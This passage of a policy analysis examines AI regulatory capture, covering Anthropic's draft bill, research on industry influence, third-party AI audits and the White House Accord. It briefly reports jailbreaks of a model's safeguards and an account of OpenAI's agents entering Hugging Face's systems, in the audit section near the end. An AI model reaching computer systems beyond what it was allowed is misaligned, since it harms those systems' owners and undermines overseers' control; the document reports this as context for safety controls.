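By the time Amodei admitted this, the criticism had spread beyond the draft. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports the statement's central complaint, that Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause on its own. By 24 November they had counted more than 1,000 signatories, ranging from safety researchers to supporters of faster AI development. These signatories are unlikely to agree on what the law should require, so the statement is better evidence of distrust in Anthropic than of support for any particular bill.

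Amodei addressed the same complaint in his essay of 30 November. He wrote that a company that leads the industry can do more to move others towards safer practices, but that its lead also speeds up the whole field. He conceded that Anthropic had made many mistakes in handling this tension, but said it had often given up revenue or part of its lead for safety.

### Testing the two accusations

The draft gives little support to the accusation that Anthropic wanted to burden its smaller rivals. Its most obvious new cost was the independent evaluation, and the loose rules that angered safety advocates would have kept evaluations cheap. If evaluators can certify themselves, more of them enter the business and fees fall, which helps small developers most. A licensing system like the FRONTIER Act's would probably admit fewer evaluators and let them charge more. Licensing may well be worth the added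 cost, but a company trying to raise its rivals' costs would have preferred it.

The security rules are more likely to burden small developers, because the cost of complying depends little on a company's size. How many small developers would have had to pay depends on the draft's compliance threshold, which neither Hashim nor Stanciuc reports. Policy Gradients notes that the FRONTIER Act would require every frontier developer, regardless of size, to publish a report on each new frontier model and to report serious incidents. The Office of Rep. Obernolte says that the bill ties coverage to spending on AI research to spare smaller companies. SB 53's revenue threshold better protects a newcomer that spends heavily on research before it sells anything.

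One of Cimino's promised revisions could also affect competition. If it lets states regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model, they could pass rules that open-weight developers cannot meet. California's legislators eventually avoided this problem in SB 1047.

The other accusation, that Anthropic wanted weak rules for itself, has much more support in the draft. The court petition, the judge's duty to consider harm to the developer, and the ban on new federal standards would have made it harder for officials to restrict Anthropic's products, which the government had done four months before the leak. The draft would have required the Commerce Department to persuade a judge that the jailbreak Amazon found in Fable 5 posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak had exposed only minor flaws, so the petition would probably have failed.

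Cimino said, however, that the draft would not replace export controls, which the government used in June. If he is right, officials could issue the same order again under the bill. His statement appears to conflict with the clause barring other agencies and officials from suspending a model, and this will have to be resolved in the revised text.

Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the draft to protect itself after a capricious government had targeted it. That motive is commercial, but it does not involve harming a competitor, because OpenAI and Google would have had the same protections. The draft therefore resembles what Moss and Carpenter call corrosive capture, in which an industry weakens the rules that apply to it. But it would also have created a federal duty to undergo independent evaluation, so it was not simple deregulation.

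The accusation about rivals fits the pacing proposal better. A legal limit on the pace of AI development could preserve Anthropic's lead by restricting its competitors while it was ahead. But the limit would also restrict Anthropic, at a time when the company was telling investors how fast it could grow. The five principles do not specify whether Congress would limit each company's rate of progress or set one ceiling for all of them, and who would gain depends on that choice.

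Congress had passed neither the FRONTIER Act nor a version of Anthropic's draft by early December, and unpassed bills lapse when a new Congress meets in January. Democrats will then control both chambers. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democratic leaders want to pass an AI law, though they may face resistance from the White House.

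## How researchers look for influence and infer motive

Critics of Anthropic's draft bill inferred what the company wanted from the bill's clauses. David Sacks inferred it from the company's warnings, and opponents of the 2009 tobacco law pointed to Philip Morris's market share. Scholars of regulatory capture have reasoned in much the same way for decades, but some now think such inferences prove very little.

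### A standard of proof

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, turn their strict definition of capture into three things that an accuser ought to show:

1. What the public interest required, stated precisely enough that someone could prove the statement wrong.
2. That policy moved away from the public interest and towards what the industry wanted.
3. That the industry intended this, and that its actions plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change.

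Earlier research often showed only who had benefited. Stigler recommended this approach, writing that a law's "truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects". The economist Roger Noll objected that every regulation moves money from some people to others, so a search for winners is almost certain to find some. In 1992, for example, the economist Kip Viscusi noted that large firms had stopped asking for changes to a federal limit on cotton dust once they complied with it. He presumed that the cost of complying now kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss reply that a rule can also survive because American laws are hard to change, or because the public likes it.

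A company and the public may also want the same thing. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the radio spectrum to broadcasting, and scholars commonly blamed established stations that wanted to limit competition. Moss and Carpenter report in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that a closer look at the records showed no sign of improper pressure from the stations. Listeners and manufacturers had also supported the decision, because it kept costs down and reception good.

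Even a damning private letter may not prove that an industry captured its regulator. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new federal railway commission. He predicted that the older it got, the more it would take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the railways captured the commission. But it only shows what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected, and researchers would have to examine the commission's decisions to find out whether he was right.

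Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard will miss some real cases, but they think false diagnoses are far more common. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once controlled entry to the American airline business, comes closest to meeting it, but even there they find the proof of the industry's role incomplete. New Rambler Review calls their definition "exceptionally demanding". Hydrolevel's case has unusually good evidence of intent and action because a lawsuit and a Senate inquiry brought out documents and testimony. But the case concerned one ruling by a private body, and the definition requires consistent or repeated influence.

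The first requirement is the hardest to meet when the subject is AI. Carpenter suggested in ProMarket that researchers could measure the public interest by what Congress wrote into law. That works when an agency departs from its statute, but less well when the company helped shape the statute, as Philip Morris tried to do. Congress also has not yet passed a general law on AI safety that researchers could use as the measure. Coglianese adds in *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* that people's judgements also depend on their values and on what they assume would have happened otherwise.

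### Interviews and press coverage

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* draws on 17 interviews with specialists, held in January and February 2024. Most of them did not think that companies had captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence industry had. The specialists mainly feared weak or absent rules, while the public argument at the time was about licences. Between them, they named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Specialists who disagree about the goal will also disagree about whether a policy has departed from it.

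The interviewers did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models, so the companies' own account is missing. They also showed people a table of possible channels of influence before asking which ones mattered, which may have raised the counts, such as the 10 interviews in which people named influence over academic research. The interviews are a useful baseline for what informed outsiders believed before most of the fights over state bills, but they do not establish what companies did.

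In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of influence, including lobbying, private meetings, hyping technology and "playing victim", and searched 100 news articles for them. They found 249 instances. The claim that regulation stifles innovation was the most common justification for opposing rules, appearing in 16 articles.

The researchers drew 25 of the articles at random from 100 that experts had shared in a private forum, all about regulation and attempts to influence it. The other 75 were Reuters reports published around the time of the negotiations on the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. To find them, the researchers started with 24,629 search results, kept only Reuters articles with relevant words in their titles, such as "OpenAI" or "antitrust", and sampled from the 181 that remained after a manual check.

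Two people labelled each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, agreed on at least one for 44, and agreed on none for 35. They then discussed the differences and dropped any label they could not agree on. For example, one had labelled a partnership between Mistral and a German defence company as economic coercion of a government. They removed that label after narrowing the definition to explicit threats. Discussion corrects mistakes, but they initially agreed so little that another team might well have reached a count other than 249.

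Researchers can use a sample of press coverage to see which tactics reporters notice and which arguments companies and officials use in public, but not to measure how common the tactics are. Lobbying appeared in ten of the 25 articles from the forum but only about two of the 75 from Reuters. Companies surely lobbied during the AI Act negotiations, but most lobbying happens in private and produces no news story. OpenAI's white paper on the Act, for example, stayed out of the news until a magazine requested it.

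Many of the 249 instances would also not meet Carpenter's standard. Exaggerating a product or breaking copyright law may deserve criticism, but neither act shows that any rule changed. Birhane and colleagues call their study descriptive and write that it does not measure how much capture occurs. Yet they urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, a stronger conclusion than these counts can support.

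### What companies put in writing

American agencies usually have to invite public comments before they issue a rule, and anyone can read most of the comments. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner has argued that well-resourced companies can gain control of the process by submitting more technical material than anyone else can answer. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues tested part of this idea in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), which covers 40 federal requests for comment about AI. They collected 13,698 comments and kept 2,664 after removing mass mailings, duplicates and anything shorter than two pages. They then used an AI model to extract every source each comment cited.

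Companies' comments cited less evidence than those of any other type of organisation, the opposite of what we would expect if companies were overwhelming officials with evidence. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while a comment of the same length cited between nine and ten if it came from a university and about nine if it came from a civil society group. Universities cited roughly eight times as many research articles as businesses did. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that companies can capture regulators through the information in public comments alone. They also see a conflict between how little evidence companies cite and how often companies call for evidence-based policy.

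Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, and government sources more than twice as often. The associations often represent the same companies, so a company may leave the detailed argument to its association. Organisations of every type also cited their own work, but 38 commenters, 5% of the total, made 55% of these citations. Of those 38, 13 were civil society groups and 10 were businesses.

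The results have several limits. In a hand-checked set, about 18% of the citing sentences the model extracted were wrong. The researchers left out reports attached as supplements, where a company trying to overwhelm an agency might put its material, although only 165 submissions had more than one attachment. The business group included any company that commented, so its average could hide unusual behaviour by the few that build frontier models. Citations are also a poor measure of information, because a developer can describe unpublished tests of its own model without citing anything, and officials may have no other source for them.

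Tran and colleagues also did not measure whether the comments changed any rule. They cite earlier research that found businesses influenced final rules more than other commenters did. They also cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. The companies that cite little may still get the rules they want through meetings, testimony or campaign money.

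### Safety techniques that help a company avoid rules

A company can also influence regulation through the design of its products. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) distinguish technology that lets a company avoid an existing law from technology that helps it obtain a more favourable one. They borrow this distinction from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who made it in 2003, when people were using file-sharing programs to get around copyright law.

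End-to-end encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the sender and the recipient can read them, is an example of avoidance. It protects users' privacy and saves the company the cost of answering official demands for messages, because the company has no readable copies to hand over. Google made a related argument about the AI Act. It told European officials that developers should prioritize privacy-protecting techniques, and that these techniques would make it hard to prove compliance with the draft's training-data requirements.

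Safety tests can serve the second purpose. OpenAI told the federal government in 2023 that such tests were "nascent", and Anthropic argued in 2024 that California should not legislate "too prescriptively, too early" because the science of testing models was still young. Yew and Judge argue that statements like these present companies as the technical authorities and direct officials towards voluntary standards.

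They set aside the question of whether the techniques protect people. Their analysis of company documents therefore shows a benefit to the company but not what the company intended. Later conduct can help show intention. A company that sincerely thinks the science is too young for rules should accept rules as the science improves. By 2026 Anthropic was asking for mandatory tests, which supports reading its 2024 letter as sincere, although its draft federal bill would have let the evaluators certify themselves.

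### Calls for more evidence

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, examine another way to delay regulation, demanding more proof that a danger exists. They invite readers to guess the origin of three quotations that sound very similar. One comes from a doctor who testified about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and one from a 2024 letter by members of Congress opposing SB 1047.

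But the merit of the same sentence depends on how much evidence exists at the time, so it can be wrong about tobacco and still be right about something else. Casper and colleagues allow for this by distinguishing substantive rules from process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, and uncertainty can be a legitimate reason to postpone them. Process rules govern how developers work, for instance by requiring incident reports. These rules produce the missing evidence, so a lack of evidence is a reason to adopt them sooner.

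They mainly criticise *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by 17 academics. They write that five of the 17, including a vice-president at Meta and Databricks co-founder Ion Stoica, who had criticised SB 1047, had industry ties that the article did not disclose. A note added to the article in October 2024 said that several authors had unlisted affiliations, which it did not name, and that the article reflected only their personal views.

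The article has a reasonable answer to the charge of delay, because it sets a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal policy" and also supports incident reporting, monitoring and research into risks. Casper and colleagues object that these proposals are too vague to act on and give regulators no particular role. They also quote Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in the companies concerned, whose condition was more demanding. He wanted no new kind of regulation until researchers knew what risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems.

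Demanding evidence is also the public's best protection against a company that exaggerates a danger to hurt a competitor. Harold Brown's critics were right to ask for a fair comparison of alternating and direct current. The test of such a demand is whether the person making it says what evidence would be enough and supports the rules that would produce it.

### Signs of motive

Carpenter wrote in ProMarket that society has not settled on "the red flags, and the warning signs" of capture. The cases from Edison to Anthropic suggest some facts to check. Each is useful only if a company trying to hurt a rival would be more likely to produce it than one that was honestly worried.

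Differences between what a company says in private and in public are often the most revealing, as they were at Philip Morris. But private documents usually come out only through lawsuits, leaks or information requests, and the people who wrote them may have exaggerated. Companies also have reason to write less down, so a lack of incriminating documents is weak evidence of innocence. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice against recording dangers in documents that an opposing lawyer could use.

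Working out who would pay for a rule also helps. Brown's 300-volt limit, for example, would have burdened only Edison's rivals. However, Noll's objection applies here, because almost every rule costs some companies more than others.

A company's support for a rule that binds the company itself is good evidence of sincerity when the rule is expensive to follow. It is weaker evidence when the company already does what the rule requires, as the leading developers largely did before SB 53. A company may also endorse a strict bill because it expects the bill to fail, as researchers suspected of Philip Morris in 2004, or because it fears something stricter. Accepting a loss before anyone is asking for a law, as Elihu Thomson's firm did, is stronger evidence of sincerity.

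Timing can show whether a belief came before the commercial motive or appeared only once it was useful. Edison predicted deaths from Westinghouse's system in 1886, before he had lost much business to it. OpenAI turned against required approval once it had far more to lose from a delay. But one event can create both a danger and a competitor, as the release of Kimi K3 did. A warning issued that week would be consistent with either concern about safety or commercial interest.

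When a sponsor hides its funding, as the railways did in their campaign against heavy trucks, the secrecy suggests that it expected people to discount the message if they knew who paid for it. But sponsors often choose people who already agree with them, so a secret payment does not prove that the money changed the recipient's opinion. Open funding can also influence research. Carpenter warned in ProMarket that universities, which might seem the natural place to measure capture, increasingly depend on money from companies and government.

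The last check is whether outsiders can reproduce the danger. The British government's tests of Claude Mythos Preview confirmed much of what Anthropic had said about the model's ability to attack software, but they could not reveal the company's motive. If outsiders fail to reproduce a result, the company may have exaggerated, or the outsiders may have lacked access to the model.

### An invented company

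Suppose a company called Tarn sells access to a closed AI model that designs proteins, and has revenue of $400 million a year. A smaller company, Sedge, publishes an open-weight model for the same work and earns $30 million a year by helping customers use it. In May, Tarn announces that people with no training in biology used Sedge's model to plan how to produce a toxin. It asks the state legislature to require every developer to check users' identities and record what they do. Tarn already checks identities, but Sedge would have to withdraw its model because it cannot check the users of a model that anyone can download.

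The costs and potential gains point to a commercial motive. The rule would add $1 million a year to Tarn's record-keeping costs. If half of Sedge's business moved to Tarn, and Tarn kept 60 cents of each extra dollar, it would gain $9 million. Tarn also volunteers for a yearly outside audit of its own model, which would cost $2 million and still leave it $6 million ahead. Tarn opposes a clause that would make developers liable for harm, but it might do so whether it wanted to hurt Sedge or only feared lawsuits.

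Tarn's private papers support both explanations. Two years before Sedge existed, Tarn's head of safety sent an email asking for identity checks on the company's own customers. Tarn introduced them and lost $12 million a year in sales. The head of safety was therefore worried before there was a rival to hurt, and the company acted on that worry at its own expense. The head of sales later noticed an advantage, writing in a leaked memo that the rule "solves Sedge". Neither document shows why the chief executive approved the campaign.

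Tarn made its announcement five weeks after its largest customer left for Sedge. The timing looks suspicious, but Sedge had released a much stronger model just before the customer left, which could explain both the lost customer and the new danger. Tarn had also given $300,000 to a biosecurity institute, which testified for the rule without mentioning the gift. The institute should have disclosed the gift, though it had published the same recommendation a year before receiving the money.

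A university team then repeats the experiment. Tarn reported that volunteers completed nine of ten planning steps with Sedge's model and three with a search engine. The university's volunteers complete six with the model and four with the search engine. The danger seems real but much smaller than Tarn said. Tarn may have exaggerated, or its staff may have been better at showing volunteers how to prompt the model.

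Carpenter's standard does not resolve the case either. Whether the public interest requires the rule depends on how people weigh two extra steps towards a toxin against the loss of a free research tool. Policy did move in Tarn's direction. The legislature's first draft covered only paid services, and the second also covers downloads. But the bill's sponsor says she made the change after reading the university's results, not Tarn's.

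Another way to test Tarn's motive is to see whether it supports Sedge's offer to retrain its model without the data on toxins. Retraining would remove most of the danger and let people go on downloading the model. If Tarn supported the offer, it would be giving up its $6 million, and the suspicion would weaken considerably. Tarn replies that users could easily train the knowledge back in. Outside researchers could test this by trying it, and legislators would then know whether Sedge's remedy works. Even if Tarn's objection proved sound, they still wouldn't know its motive, because a company that only wanted Sedge gone would have raised the same objection.

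## How legislatures and regulators guard against self-interested safety claims

Legislators can evaluate Tarn's rule without finding out why Tarn wants it. They can have someone without a stake test Sedge's model, require witnesses to disclose who funds them, and limit what the rule costs a small firm. Governments have tried versions of all three for AI, mostly since 2023.

### Tests by public bodies

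The UK AI Security Institute and the American CAISI sell no models, so they have no commercial reason to exaggerate or downplay a danger. Their results have been both favorable and unfavorable to the companies. The British institute supported Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos Preview, but it also got past some of Fable 5's safeguards within hours.

Neither body can compel a developer to hand over a model. Both can download open-weight models and buy access to closed ones like any other customer, but they need the developer's consent to test a closed model before its release or with its safeguards removed. A developer could refuse after an unwelcome report, or allow too little time for testing. This also skews the public evidence, because the institutes can examine an open-weight model for as long as they like but study its closed competitor largely on terms set by the company that sells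 it.

The EU's AI Act reduces regulators' dependence on developers' own safety claims by letting the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model and fine a developer that refuses. The Commission still needs staff who can use that access well.

Public testers also answer to politicians. CAISI belongs to a department whose secretary promotes American AI, and it was under a stop-work order for most of the dispute over Fable 5. Joint work with another country offers some protection. If American officials had wanted to exaggerate the danger of Kimi K3, they would have had to persuade the British staff who co-wrote the report.

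### Disclosure of lobbying and funding

American companies that employ lobbyists must report every quarter how much they spent, which bills and subjects they lobbied on, and which agencies and houses of Congress they contacted. They don't have to name the officials they met or say what they asked for. A filing could show that a company had lobbied on the FRONTIER Act, but not whether it wanted to keep or remove the licensing of evaluators, and commercial interests usually lie in such details.

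The EU's Transparency Register lists organisations that lobby EU institutions, along with their budgets and clients. European commissioners and senior officials are supposed to meet only registered lobbyists and to publish a record of the meetings. But the register does not include the documents that companies give to officials. OpenAI's white paper on the AI Act, for example, became public only because *TIME* requested it.

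According to *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief by von Knebel from the Canadian AI institute Mila, Peru's communications and energy regulators release each final decision with a table of the comments they received and their reasons for accepting or rejecting them. A similar table for an AI rule would help outsiders trace a clause to the company that proposed it, unless the company made its case in a private meeting.

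Funding disclosure rules also have gaps. The US House of Representatives asks outside witnesses to disclose federal grants and payments from foreign governments, but not gifts from companies. An institute like the one Tarn paid could therefore testify without mentioning the money.

The tobacco case shows that disclosure can reveal a company's motives and still change little. McDaniel and Malone published Philip Morris's private reasons for wanting regulation four years before Congress passed the 2009 law, and health groups that knew of the company's interest supported the law. Disclosure helps legislators decide how far to trust a claim, but they need other evidence to judge whether it is true.

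### Officials who come from industry or leave for it

American law bars federal officials from taking part in decisions that affect their own finances, unless they receive a waiver or an exemption applies. It also bars senior officials from lobbying their former agency for a year after they leave.

The evidence on this "revolving door" is mixed. Von Knebel cites research showing that regulatory commissioners who later took industry jobs became more supportive of industry during their last year in office. But other studies found that companies often preferred to hire regulators who had been tougher than average. A tough regulator may know the rules better and so be more useful to an employer. If so, the hope of a company job could encourage officials to become experts as well as to be lenient.

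The danger therefore seems greatest shortly before an official leaves. Federal law already requires officials to step aside from matters that affect a company with which they are negotiating a job, but this rule is hard to apply to an official who only hopes for an offer. A longer ban on industry work would deal with that, but it would also put off recruits. This could be an especially serious problem in AI, where many of the people who understand the most advanced models work for the companies that build them.

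### Balanced committees

A government that appoints an expert committee can reserve seats for groups with different interests. This approach did not work well for the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which wrote ethical guidelines before the AI Act. Only four of its 52 members were ethicists, and one participant complained of its "extreme industrial weight". According to von Knebel, the group removed proposed "red lines" on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens so that the guidelines would present a positive vision.

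The group's guidelines were not binding, however, and its decision did not settle the law. The AI Act later banned some kinds of social scoring and restricted live facial recognition by police. The Act does not cover military uses such as autonomous weapons.

A committee seat does little for an organisation that can't afford to prepare for meetings. The Canada Energy Regulator pays individuals and non-industry nonprofits to study a project's likely effects and take part in its hearings. AI committees could do the same, for example by paying a consumer group to hire an engineer who could spot a weak test for bias. Officials would have to award the money by published criteria, because otherwise they might fund only critics they find agreeable.

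Voting rules also matter. The steel companies in Boston got around a balanced panel by packing the meeting that could overrule it, and consumer groups on JTC 21 have no vote.

### Expertise inside government

All these remedies depend on officials who can recognise a bad argument. Von Knebel argues that understaffed regulators come to rely on companies for information and sometimes for staff. The brief's main cautionary example is Boeing, which won the right to certify much of its own work. According to von Knebel, this arrangement let safety problems go undetected and contributed to the 737 MAX disasters.

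Governments that can't afford to hire experts can borrow them. Canada plans to bring 50 outside leaders into its public service from technology, finance, science and other fields. But the government loses their knowledge when they leave, unless they train permanent staff. Some regulators also run "sandboxes", in which companies test new products under supervision and with relaxed rules, as Britain's financial regulator has done since 2016. Officials learn how the products work, but a program can cost a six-figure sum or more, and the companies inside it may get better treatment than those outside.

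Governments can also weaken their experts through the way they fund them, whether with industry fees or taxes. Drug companies' fees fund much of the FDA's drug review. Von Knebel associates this dependence with faster approvals, but also with more drugs being withdrawn for safety reasons after they reach the market. Tax money avoids that dependence, but legislators can cut it. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) gives the example of BIS, the bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips, which lacked money and relied on outdated computer systems even though both parties often supported its work. Ball, who later advised the Trump White House, adds that the British and American AI institutes had by most accounts hired able staff, so governments can attract experts when they try.

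### Who hires the auditor

Outside auditors can supply expertise that governments lack, but the company under review usually chooses and pays them. In finance, for example, listed American companies have for decades had to pay an accounting firm to check their accounts, and investors rely on the firm's opinion.

Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* cites the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen as evidence that one fraud can destroy an auditor. The advocacy group, which advised legislators on AI audit laws, argues that firms stake their reputations on each audit. But the risk of ruin did not stop Andersen from approving the energy company Enron's misleading accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $52 million, more than half of it for work other than the audit.

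Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. A company still pays its auditor, but an independent committee of its board, instead of its managers, now hires the auditor. The auditor can't sell the same client most kinds of consulting, and a public oversight board inspects auditors' work.

Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Esther Duflo and three other economists worked with the state regulator to test a different system at a randomly chosen group of plants. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the plants cut their pollution.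 The economists introduced the changes together, so the results don't show which one mattered most.

The pressure to please a client could be stronger in AI than in accounting. A large accounting firm has thousands of clients, but there are only a handful of frontier developers. An evaluator whose only clients are three of these developers, each paying the same fee, would lose a third of its income if one left.

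An audit can also mislead without being dishonest. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) describes an evaluator that agrees to examine only a few safeguards and then issues a favourable report. Customers may take the report as an endorsement of the whole system. The evaluator may even have helped design the safeguards. Desai wants evaluators to disclose such ties, explain their methods and submit to independent review. Even a careful evaluator may lack good tests, because AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, as Krywko points out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

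Three states passed laws on AI auditing in 2026. Illinois requires frontier developers to undergo an annual independent audit and regulates auditors' access and the publication of results. California created a public registry and barred unregistered auditors from offering AI audits. It also told a state agency to convene working groups on standards for auditors. Virginia ordered a study of how to license AI auditors.

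Auditors have a commercial interest in these rules. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assessments. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), also by a commercial auditor, argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from careless ones who undercut them. That may well be true, but the same rules could also protect established auditors from cheaper competitors who are just as careful. A licence can also protect reviewers without making them reliable. Von Knebel reports that credit rating agencies lobbied for an official designation that kept newcomers out, and that the resulting oligopoly contributed to the 2008 financial crisis.

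### The White House Accord

The largest commitment to outside auditing of AI is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists the accord's four layers as controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight.

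The one-page Accord had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies agreed to several, which Stan (2026) sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

- **By 31 December 2026**, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls.
- **By 31 January 2027**, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

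The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement that the controls are meant to stop models from reaching computer systems in unexpected ways. This is a real danger, since OpenAI's agents have entered Hugging Face's systems.

A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, but Stan notes that the auditor has no deadline for finishing. Desai objects that the Accord doesn't define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. The board committee resembles the one that Sarbanes-Oxley requires, but its stated task is to review compliance, not to choose the auditor.

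Supporters and critics of stricter rules both found something to like in the Accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks credited the companies with "accepting responsibility" for safety. The Accord's text mentions possible future "laws or regulations". If Congress later builds on the companies' internal standards, competitors will have to follow rules first drafted by six incumbents.

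### Sparing small firms

Audits and paperwork cost small firms more in proportion to their revenue. Desai accepts that oversight will have gaps if audits are too expensive for smaller developers. American financial law already allows for the expense. Small listed companies must assess their own financial controls, but they don't have to pay an auditor to check the assessment.

The EU's AI Act sets lower maximum fines for small companies. A large company that breaks the rules on high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. For a small company, the maximum is the lower of the two, so a start-up with revenue of €10 million risks a fine of up to €300,000 instead of €15 million. The Act also gives small firms priority access to its regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test AI systems under supervision.

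Exemptions like SB 53's depend on the threshold legislators choose. Ball shares Andreessen Horowitz's worry that a threshold based on computing power will cover more companies over time, and adds that it can miss a new kind of model that gets its abilities from later training. He would instead regulate frontier companies and cover all their models, including those they use only internally. The FRONTIER Act takes a similar approach by tying coverage to research spending.

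Any exemption leaves some risk uncovered, as Newsom argued when he vetoed SB 1047. Large companies can also cite the burden on small ones to get a rule weakened for everyone. Legislators can test whether that concern is sincere by offering to exempt small firms and keep the rule for the rest.

### Ball's private regulators

Ball doubts that safeguards can protect a central AI regulator from capture. He thinks that even without corruption, ordinary contact leads officials to defer to the companies they regulate, because the companies know more. He worries at least as much about other industries. In his view, technology companies have rarely sought rules to keep out competitors, while teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies all have reason to slow down AI. A single agency would give them all one place to lobby, and they might, for instance, ask it to require a licensed professional to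 review any AI output that competes with that profession's work.

He proposes a market in regulation instead. Government would authorise and oversee several private bodies, and a developer could choose to join one. That body would check that the developer met a higher standard of care than the law otherwise requires. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of the model could not sue the developer for damages. The bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking. If one body demanded too much, developers could move to another or stay out and keep their ordinary liability.

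Ball credits the idea mainly to a 2023 paper by legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The plan would give companies like Anthropic valuable legal protection, though Clark's involvement doesn't discredit the idea.

Competition could also work against the public. Developers are the private bodies' customers, so a body may attract more business by being lenient, as the pollution auditors in Gujarat were. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this and relies on government to oversee the bodies. But the overseers would need the same expertise, money and resistance to lobbying that he doubts a central regulator would have. Companies could also lobby over which bodies the government authorises.

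The legal shield has its own drawbacks. Someone injured through misuse of a certified model would lose a possible source of compensation. Gabriel Weil raised a similar objection to OpenAI's favoured bill in Illinois, though Ball would require more of developers than the published safety plan in that bill. The shield could also favour incumbents, because a newcomer that couldn't afford certification would face lawsuits that its certified competitors were protected from.

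Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has instead proposed a single private body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which American brokers fund and the federal government supervises. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before release. With only one body, developers couldn't choose a more lenient one. But the largest developers might shape its tests to suit themselves, so smaller companies and the public would depend on the government's supervision.

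### Officials who favour or punish companies

Officials can misuse safety powers even when no company has captured their agency. They may spare a company that supports the government or delay the products of one that has criticised it. Outsiders would have trouble telling such misuse from caution, especially if the evidence were secret. The June 2026 order against Anthropic raised suspicion of misuse because the company was already in a dispute with the administration, though officials cited a specific security report.

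Voluntary arrangements don't remove this danger. A company that needs export licences, government contracts or quick approval of its customers has reason to sign whatever the president offers, so its signature is poor evidence that it agrees with the terms or wrote them to suit itself.

Published criteria that apply to every developer make unequal treatment easier to detect, and written reasons and a quick appeal help correct it. Under the FRONTIER Act, however, the hearing would come only after the suspension, and customers could move to a competitor before then. A company could therefore gain from raising a false alarm about a rival even if the rival later won its appeal. To discourage this, officials could disclose who warned them and what that source stood to gain, unless doing so would endanger a whistleblower.
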